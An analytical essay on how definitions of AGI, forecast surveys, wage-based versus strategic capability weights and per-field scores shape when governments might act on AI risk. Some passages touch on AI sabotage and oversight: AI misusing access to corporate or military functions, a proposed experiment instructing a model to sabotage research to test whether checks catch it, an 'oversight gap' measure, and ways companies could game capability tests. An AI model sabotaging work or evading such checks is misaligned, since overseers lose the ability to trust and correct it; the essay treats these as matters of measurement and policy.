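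Wage shares are only a partial measure of this danger because they indicate how much work AI could take over, not who would own the AI. If AI did half of all work, that would be much less worrying with a thousand competing suppliers than with one. To track concentrated power, governments would also need to follow the share of income that goes to workers, the number of AI suppliers and their market shares, and how much armies and ministries depend on them.

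Broad automation could also make the dangers on the lists worse. METR points out that AI running major corporate, military or government functions could misuse its access to power and resources for sabotage if its aims conflicted with people's. A system with modest hacking skills might do great damage if a bank had already let it control payments. A threshold based only on hacking skill would miss this danger, which depends on how widely employers use the system.

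The lists can also become shorter. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The EU code lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and also requires companies to look for other risks to society as a whole. It therefore covers more than the Californian law, though each company still has considerable freedom to decide which of those other risks matter.

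Company frameworks have a practical reason to leave out job loss. Companies usually respond to a dangerous model by guarding it against theft and blocking harmful requests, and neither would help an accountant whose employer no longer needs her. Governments have better tools, and they can wait to see the effects on jobs because they already publish employment figures every month.

Waiting makes less sense when the risk is concentrated power. Workers can use bargaining and votes to influence employers and governments that still need them, but they may lose much of that influence once AI can do their jobs. By the time official statistics showed a large fall in wages, the people who controlled the AI might be strong enough to block any change. A government that wanted to act earlier could set its own trigger based on the share of paid work that AI can do, which would be useful even if AI never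 became able to make a weapon.

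## How the definition changes the forecast

A government that sets a trigger also needs some idea of when AI might reach it. Published forecasts for human-level AI range from the early 2030s to 2116, and forecasters who give very different dates have often answered different questions.

### The questions behind the dates

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, released its fourth round of results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), respondents put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. They put the automation of all occupations at 2098, down from 2116. As before, both questions were about AI's ability to do the work, not its actual use.

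AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. They answered in December 2024, so their views were 21 months old when the survey was published. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel a stricter question. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must be on sale, so a system that a laboratory kept for its own research wouldn't count. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists.

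In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, and would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used an easier test. Machines had to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

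The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, forecasts a much narrower event. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't require the company to fire anyone. In April, the project gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030, and by August its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would delay the real date.

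OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's target for its own work, with no probability attached.

Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They think the site's version of AGI is easier to reach because its criteria must be checkable.

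The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* forecasts separately when AI will be able to do knowledge-work jobs and when it will actually do them. It gives even odds that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of these jobs by 2034, and even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that point.

| Who answered | Event | Even odds by | Actual use required? |
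|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | every task | 2047 | no |
| AI researchers, 2023 | every occupation | 2116 | no |
| AI researchers, 2024 | every task | 2042 | no |
| AI researchers, 2024 | every occupation | 2098 | no |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 | no, but it must be on sale |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 | no, but it must be on sale |
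| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | about 2033 | no |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | no |
| Astral Codex Ten | half of knowledge-work jobs | up to about ten years later | yes |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 and mid-2030 | no |
| OpenAI | automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | no |

### When one group answers several questions

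The table can't show how much of the spread comes from the definitions, because the groups also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the cleanest comparison, because its members also forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, with 80 per cent success. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Each group's median for AGI was 19 or 20 years later than its median for the software tasks, while the two groups differed by two or three years. Members of the public gave a later date for the software tasks, 2037.

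The difference between people is much larger when the comparison is with the AI Futures Project. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gives an 80 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2035. His next milestone is AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Each run of his model caps the time between the two milestones at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with each option equally likely. This implies at least a 60 per cent chance of reaching the second milestone by January 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would give roughly a 30 per cent chance of AGI by then, even though their definition requires less skill. Halstead's assumption of full speed and the panel's requirement that the system be on sale explain some of the gap, but he also expects faster progress.

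In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public the same questions.

| | AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | 91% | over half |
| American public | 39% of adults | 5% of workers |

Staff were 52 points more likely than other Americans to expect the discovery. Changing the question lowered the public's figure by 34 points and the staff's by up to about 40, so the choice of respondents mattered at least as much as the choice of question. The gap in the second column also reflects the groups' different jobs, since a programmer at an AI company has more reason than a nurse to expect AI to do her work. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this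 link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups seem to disagree more about how fast AI will improve than about what would follow.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October. About 47 per cent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and about 48 per cent thought the same of AI that speeds up its own development. With so few respondents, the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, with no mention of jobs or wages.

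The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to become skilled at AI research late. They gave even odds that AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, install the wiring in a new house within 17, and research and write a machine-learning paper of its own within 19. When asked which occupations would be among the last to become automatable, they chose computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. On this view, AI research is hard to automate for much the same reasons as other skilled work, and a forecast based on a broad definition gives enough warning of when AI will be able to do it.

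Experts' dates for automated AI research may be too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the difficult programming tasks in a test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. If experts underestimate programming more than other work, the true gap between automated AI research and broad automation is wider than their dates suggest.

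Clearer definitions would still leave a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts, across all its questions, came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How the wording moves the date

The way researchers ask about an event can change the forecast date, even when the event stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of existing. They asked others how likely it was within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Since nobody knows which method is more accurate, Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

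They then fitted a curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. These choices matter most for distant dates. If the furthest year in the question was 2073, a median of 2116 lies more than forty years beyond it and so depends partly on the shape of the curve.

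The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the 2016 forecast, which put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

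In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi doubts that respondents have thought this through. He asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for two human generations, even while it does the AI research.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that the order of the questions may have mattered. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold up science.

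In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would say that each had happened, and reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would answer 25 per cent for rapid progress, although she gave it no chance. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), also objected that even the slowest scenario came close to AGI. The institute revised its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

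Respondents to the 2026 AGI question give a probability directly, but their forecasts still depend on what most of the panel will agree is AGI. People who watched the same model for months still disagree about whether it is AGI, so the panel might not agree until some years after the ability exists.

### Reading a late date as a safe date

Critics of economic definitions fear that planners will read a date for broad automation as the date when danger starts. Suppose a ministry needs ten years to protect the power grid from AI-run attacks, sees the median of 2050, and schedules the work to begin in 2040. But an attacker needs only an AI system that is good at breaking into networks, and 2050 is not a forecast for that. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported the first AI system to complete its whole simulated network attack, and the Forecasting Research Institute began asking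 its experts about AGI the same month.

The ministry should also plan for dates earlier than the median forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, twenty years before their median.

Forecasters don't seem to make this mistake. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, between 69 and 72 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses within thirty years, though respondents put the automation of all occupations more than seventy years away. In 2025 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe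 and urgent risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI, AI will matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture.

The mistake is easier to find in second-hand accounts. Portfolio says the estimated date matters because it determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. That is true of dangers that come only with very general AI, but not of pathogens or network attacks. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although survey respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A policymaker who relied on the summary would read 2116 as a forecast of slow adoption.

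Governments make this mistake less than critics fear, at least in their rules. California's law and the EU's code of practice name dangerous skills directly. Advice to governments may be more prone to it. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had. Nobody appears to have documented a real government postponing safeguards because it expected AGI to arrive late, but such a decision might leave little trace, since ministries rarely announce what they have chosen not to do.

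Conditional questions would help planners avoid the mistake. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and what would happen to society, if AI reached various levels of skill in AI research. A planner could combine the answers with measurements of current models, without needing an AGI date. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, because a government can't tell from a bare probability what difference its own choices would make.

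### Predicting AI progress from company revenue

The AI Futures Project also works in the other direction, using an economic measure to predict a strategic one. It compares the annualised revenue of the leading AI company (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) with the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. If this continues, the index at which an automated coder arrives is

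E* = E + 15 × log₁₀(R*/R)

Here E is the index today, R is revenue today, and R* is the forecasters' guess at the revenue of a company that has just built an automated coder.

The August update puts the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Suppose the company's revenue is $50 billion and the forecasters guess that an automated coder would coincide with revenue of $1 trillion. E* is then about 180, which the index would reach in roughly 16 months. If the trend continues, the forecast is not very sensitive to the revenue guess, since a correct figure of $10 trillion would add only one year.

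The trend can't continue for long, because $10 trillion is nearly the whole American wage bill. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use five- to sevenfold a year as their central range. At sixfold growth, revenue would take 20 months to reach $1 trillion, and a tenfold error in the guess would shift the date by about 15 months. They also warn that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, neither of which necessarily rises with capability.

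The three forecasters give most weight to another method, which starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that engineers at AI companies now work twice as fast with AI, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. He takes 20 times normal speed as the threshold for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of spring 2028. If engineers work only 1.04 times as fast today, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030.

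Kokotajlo finds it striking that these two methods and a third, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. The update says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Revenue can still be a useful early signal. Companies buy an AI tool soon after it becomes good enough, and programmers were among the first large groups of paying users, so sales partly reflect the skills that matter for AI research. Revenue also pays for the computing power behind the next model.

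GDP responds later. If a company with $50 billion in sales grew tenfold, its sales would still equal less than 2 per cent of GDP in a $30 trillion economy. Many of those sales don't add to GDP. If a furniture maker spends $1 million on an AI system instead of an outside bookkeeping firm, the AI company's revenue rises, but the country produces the same furniture. Output grows only when the bookkeepers find other useful work or the furniture maker produces more, and both take time.

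Revenue would stop being an early signal if AI companies kept their best systems to themselves. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. A company's sales could then level off as its research sped up. Sales are an even weaker signal of ability in biology and cyber offence, because a company that blocks dangerous requests earns nothing from a model's ability to fulfil them.

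## Other ways to weight capabilities, and how much the choice matters

Wages and revenue both give little weight to AI research, biology and cyber offence, so an obvious remedy is to give those fields more weight by hand. An invented comparison shows how much more they would need. System A can do 60 per cent of ordinary paid work and nothing in the three fields. System B can do all the work in the three fields and 10 per cent of everything else. If w is the three fields' share of the total weight, the scores are

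A = 0.6 × (1 − w)

B = w + 0.1 × (1 − w)

| Weight of the three fields | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 59.8% | 10.3% |
| 0.8% (wide count of wages) | 59.5% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 54% | 19% |
| 33.3% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% |

The order flips once the three fields carry more than a third of the weight. To reach a third from a wage share of 0.3 per cent, a dollar paid to a microbiologist would need about 166 times the weight of a dollar paid to an accountant. On the wide count, it would need 62 times the weight.

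The weight at which B overtakes A depends on how far apart the two systems are in ordinary work. If A can do a share a of that work and B a share b, they tie when the three fields have a combined weight of w = (a − b)/(1 + a − b). If B could do 40 per cent of ordinary work instead of 10, it would overtake A once the three fields carried more than a sixth of the weight.

### Whether abilities rise together

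Perhaps nobody will ever build anything like System A or System B. If AI improves at accounting, programming, virology and hacking together, any set of weights will rank models in the same order. For example, suppose three successive models can do 10, 20 and 50 per cent of ordinary work, and 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the work in the three fields. Weighted by wages, they would score about 10, 20 and 50 per cent. If the three fields carried half the weight, the models would score 20, 40 and 75 per cent.

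Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between people's abilities and not simply their number. An economic definition of AGI does not specify whether the abilities it counts are correlated.

Epoch AI checked whether different tests rank AI models in the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two tests give identical rankings and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Some of this agreement arises because a 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model at almost everything. The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so we can infer little from this about biology or cyber offence.

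In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one underlying dimension accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores across 39 tests. Every test contributed positively to it, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. A second, much weaker dimension separated models good at operating software from models good at vision and hard maths. The five models highest on this dimension were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models, which may make abilities look more closely linked than they are.

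The same scores could come from two different worlds, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single ability underlies all the others, so a developer who improves it gets better results on everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Systems A and B could not exist in the deep world, but in the contingent world a laboratory could build something close to B by spending its training budget on AI research and ignoring office work.

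Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. The maths gap later narrowed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, while Claude's lead in software engineering persisted. Either general ability carried over to maths or Anthropic put more work into it, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

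Around the start of 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, argued that AI would gain the ability to transform the economy and the ability to cause a catastrophe at about the same time. If he is right, an economic definition of AGI marks the start of the danger well enough, whatever weights it uses.

Correlated abilities do not prove this, because two skills can rise exactly together and still become important years apart. Suppose general ability climbs 15 points a year on an index, AI can take over well-defended networks at 160 points, and it can do half of all paid work at 190. The danger then comes two years before the economic milestone. In the example with three models, a planner who thought it too dangerous for AI to be able to do 60 per cent of the work in the three fields would have to act on the second model, which scores only 20 per cent by wages. The planner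 could set the wage threshold at 20 per cent instead, but would need to know beforehand how the two abilities were related.

One scenario in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) is a slow timeline in which AI improves only gradually through 2035, partly because it struggles with problems that aren't self-contained. Breaking into a test network or speeding up a piece of code is fairly self-contained, unlike running a sales department. If AI followed that timeline, it could become dangerous in some fields long before it transformed the economy.

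### Uneven progress in 2026

AI's cyber-offence capabilities have grown faster than expected. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar acceleration, with a doubling time of 9.8 months measured since 2019 and 5.7 months measured since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

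Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one score and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. The tests mostly measure how well AI can exploit a known flaw. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it is unclear whether the model was also ahead of trend in finding flaws.

However, a skill can improve faster than its own earlier trend without improving faster than other skills. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) cites METR's estimate that the length of the software engineering tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. On these figures, cyber skill improved about as fast as programming skill. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a later jump in general scores as well, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November,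 above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the cyber skills of current models follow a longstanding trend and did not jump unexpectedly. Its members have an interest in appearing predictable. But even if the forum is right, a skill that improves as expected can become dangerous before AI can do most paid work.

The better evidence for uneven progress is the contrast between cyber offence and ordinary jobs. By spring 2026 an AI system could take over a simulated company network by itself. In October, Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The comparison is rough, because the simulated network had no defenders, while Epoch AI presumably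 held the models to the standard it expects of its staff.

AI's other skills are uneven too. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of their runs at its basic difficulty. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI has trouble learning from experience. Many jobs depend on that ability, but an attack on a network may depend on it less because it can be over in hours.

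Real systems in 2026 are therefore lopsided, but much less so than A and B. The choice of weights makes little difference to how they rank, because the newest models tend to lead on most tests. It matters a great deal for deciding when to act. It would also matter more if companies began training specialised systems for their own research, since customers would no longer be pushing the companies to improve everything at once.

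### Strategic weights

Strategic weights are based on how much each field affects AI progress or the chance of a catastrophe, regardless of what people in it earn. Somebody has to choose these weights, and the choice depends on which catastrophe that person has in mind.

Adding expected harm to wages would at least base the weights on an estimate. The three fields earn about $90 billion a year on the wide count, out of a national wage bill of $10.85 trillion. Systems A and B would tie if the three fields made up a third of the total, which would require an expected harm of about $5.3 trillion a year.

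A pandemic that cost the United States $16 trillion, as Cutler and Summers estimated for COVID-19, would have to strike about every three years. For a catastrophe that destroyed thirty years of American output, or about $900 trillion, a chance of 0.6 per cent a year would be enough. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak implies an expected loss of at most $48 billion a year, which would raise the three fields' weight only from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent.

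The ranking of A and B thus depends on the likelihood of extreme disasters, which nobody can measure well. AI research is even harder to weight this way, because faster progress changes how soon the other dangers arrive and how much time people have to prepare, but is not a loss in itself.

It also matters who sets the weights. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any AGI definition who wrote it, what they gain from its verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise it. A criterion can be right even if its author profits from a particular answer, but it is less suitable as a public standard. The same questions apply to strategic weights. An AI company whose models write most of its code would benefit from a low weight on AI research, and an organisation that raises money to prevent pandemics would benefit from a high weight on biology.

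A public body could publish the threat model behind its weights and revise them on a fixed schedule, which would make quiet changes harder. But in any weighted sum, weakness in one field can still hide strength in another. If the three fields shared half of the weight equally, a system that could do all biology laboratory work and nothing else would score less than 17 per cent.

### A score for each field

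With separate scores, System A gets zero in each of the three fields and System B gets 100, and nobody has to decide how much accounting should count relative to virology. Epoch AI already publishes scores for maths, software engineering and cyber skills alongside its general index. It warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A separate score for that field would show the model's strength.

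Separate scores can also show how quickly a dangerous skill spreads. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the cyber score the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A hospital or power company can use this lag to roughly estimate how long it has to prepare after a closed model gains a new skill.

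The main requirement is a good set of tests in every field, and tests become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber test suites, so that suite can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Epoch AI's scores compare AI models with one another, so they measure how hard a task is for AI, not how hard it is for people or how much damage the skill could do. Computer-based biology tests also leave out laboratory work.

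Developers who want good publicity can raise a model's scores by training it on material close to the tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) do this more aggressively. Developers can also lower the scores to avoid safeguards, by limiting how many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) the model can use in a test. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. A regulator would therefore have to set the token budget or let outsiders run the tests.

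### Acting on the highest score

A rule based on the highest score requires safeguards as soon as a system passes the limit in any one field, even if it is weak in the others. Most company frameworks work roughly like this. The rule needs no weights, and it would immediately require safeguards for System B.

Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its best performance reach different outlooks from people who judge it by its worst. A model's best skill matters most for safety, because an attacker uses the model for whatever it does best. For employment, its weakest skill matters most, since an employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper needs a system that can do every part of the job.

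System A would never trigger a highest-score rule. Like the company frameworks, such a rule would miss mass unemployment, unlisted dangers and combinations of moderate skills.

False alarms become more common as the list of fields grows. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing that a safe model has passed its limit, three independent tests will raise a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time and ten tests about 40 per cent. A company could respond by repeating any test its model failed until it got a better result, so the rule would have to set in advance how many attempts count.

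A company could also split a dangerous skill between models. Epoch AI explains that an attacker must find a weakness and then design an exploit for it. One model could be excellent at finding weaknesses and another at exploiting them, while each stays just below the limit for cyber offence as a whole. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover what a company's models can do together.

### Measuring AI research directly

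Test scores are a poor guide to AI research, because they don't measure how much of the work AI does or whether people can still follow it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Its lead author, Alan Chan of GovAI, is not the Chan of the biosecurity review.

Their measures track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI produces more code and experiments than people can review. It could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers to do more checking or by giving them better tools for it.

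Five of the 14 measures come from experiments, two from staff surveys, and seven from company records and monitoring. One experiment compares AI working alone, people working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. In another, experimenters instruct an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the company's working environment and record how often the usual checks catch it. The table covers seven of the 14 measures. Chan and colleagues describe what each one needs and misses, and the table's last column is based on those weaknesses.

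| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | tests that go beyond programming | long projects with unclear goals | leave out weak results |
| Compute as a share of research spending | accounts that separate research from other costs | whether prices or automation caused a change | move costs between categories |
| How researchers spend their time | tracking software that staff accept | thinking away from the computer | define the activities to suit itself |
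| AI's part in major decisions | an agreed list of decisions and a survey | whether the decisions were good | play down AI's role |
| Defects in work done by AI | labels on AI's work, and later review | errors that nobody catches | define "defect" narrowly |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | constant monitoring | attempts that escape detection | record them as misunderstandings |
| Number of researchers | staff records | growth in staff numbers for other reasons | give researchers other job titles |

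The spending measure shows why no single figure is enough. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on researchers and $6 billion on compute has a compute share of 67 per cent. If chip prices doubled and it bought the same number of chips, the share would rise to 80 per cent even though AI did no more of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If AI took part in more major decisions and its work also had more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

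Most of the measures also track automation that has already happened. The last step could be the most important and the hardest to see, since AI might do nearly everything while progress still depended on people to choose the direction of research. If AI then learned to do that too, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed. The number of researchers could also be misleading, because people may become more valuable just before full automation and companies may hire more of them.

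Companies would hold most of the data and might understate automation for fear of government action. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the figures and that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the fact that one laboratory was far ahead of the others.

Even accurate figures would not settle how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues give no clear threshold, and that Anthropic has published figures of this kind without proposing a level at which they would trigger limits. RAND's threshold, the automation of half of all AI research, is one of the few that have been proposed.

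### A list of research tasks

Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks could help with this, because it shows which parts of the work AI has not yet taken over. The list has six categories and splits a task in two wherever AI would plausibly automate one part much earlier than the other. Experts disagree about research "taste", such as deciding whether a training method is worth trying at a larger scale, so Epoch AI divided the work that needs it especially finely.

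The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI says that nobody knows which tasks AI must master before progress takes off. Turning the list into a percentage would bring back the problem of how to weight the tasks. With equal weights, an AI that could do 59 of 60 tasks would score 98 per cent even if the remaining task held up all the others.

A company could also raise or lower its score by changing how the list divides up tasks. Suppose AI does 30 of 60 tasks, or 50 per cent. Splitting ten of those 30 into three parts each would raise the score to 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, while splitting ten of the other 30 the same way would lower it to 37.5 per cent. To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep the list and change it only for published reasons.

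The list would need regular changes in any case. Some tasks may disappear, such as writing a memo to summarise results, if AI systems can share what they learn in other ways. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list based on how people work today would then miss the acceleration it was meant to detect.
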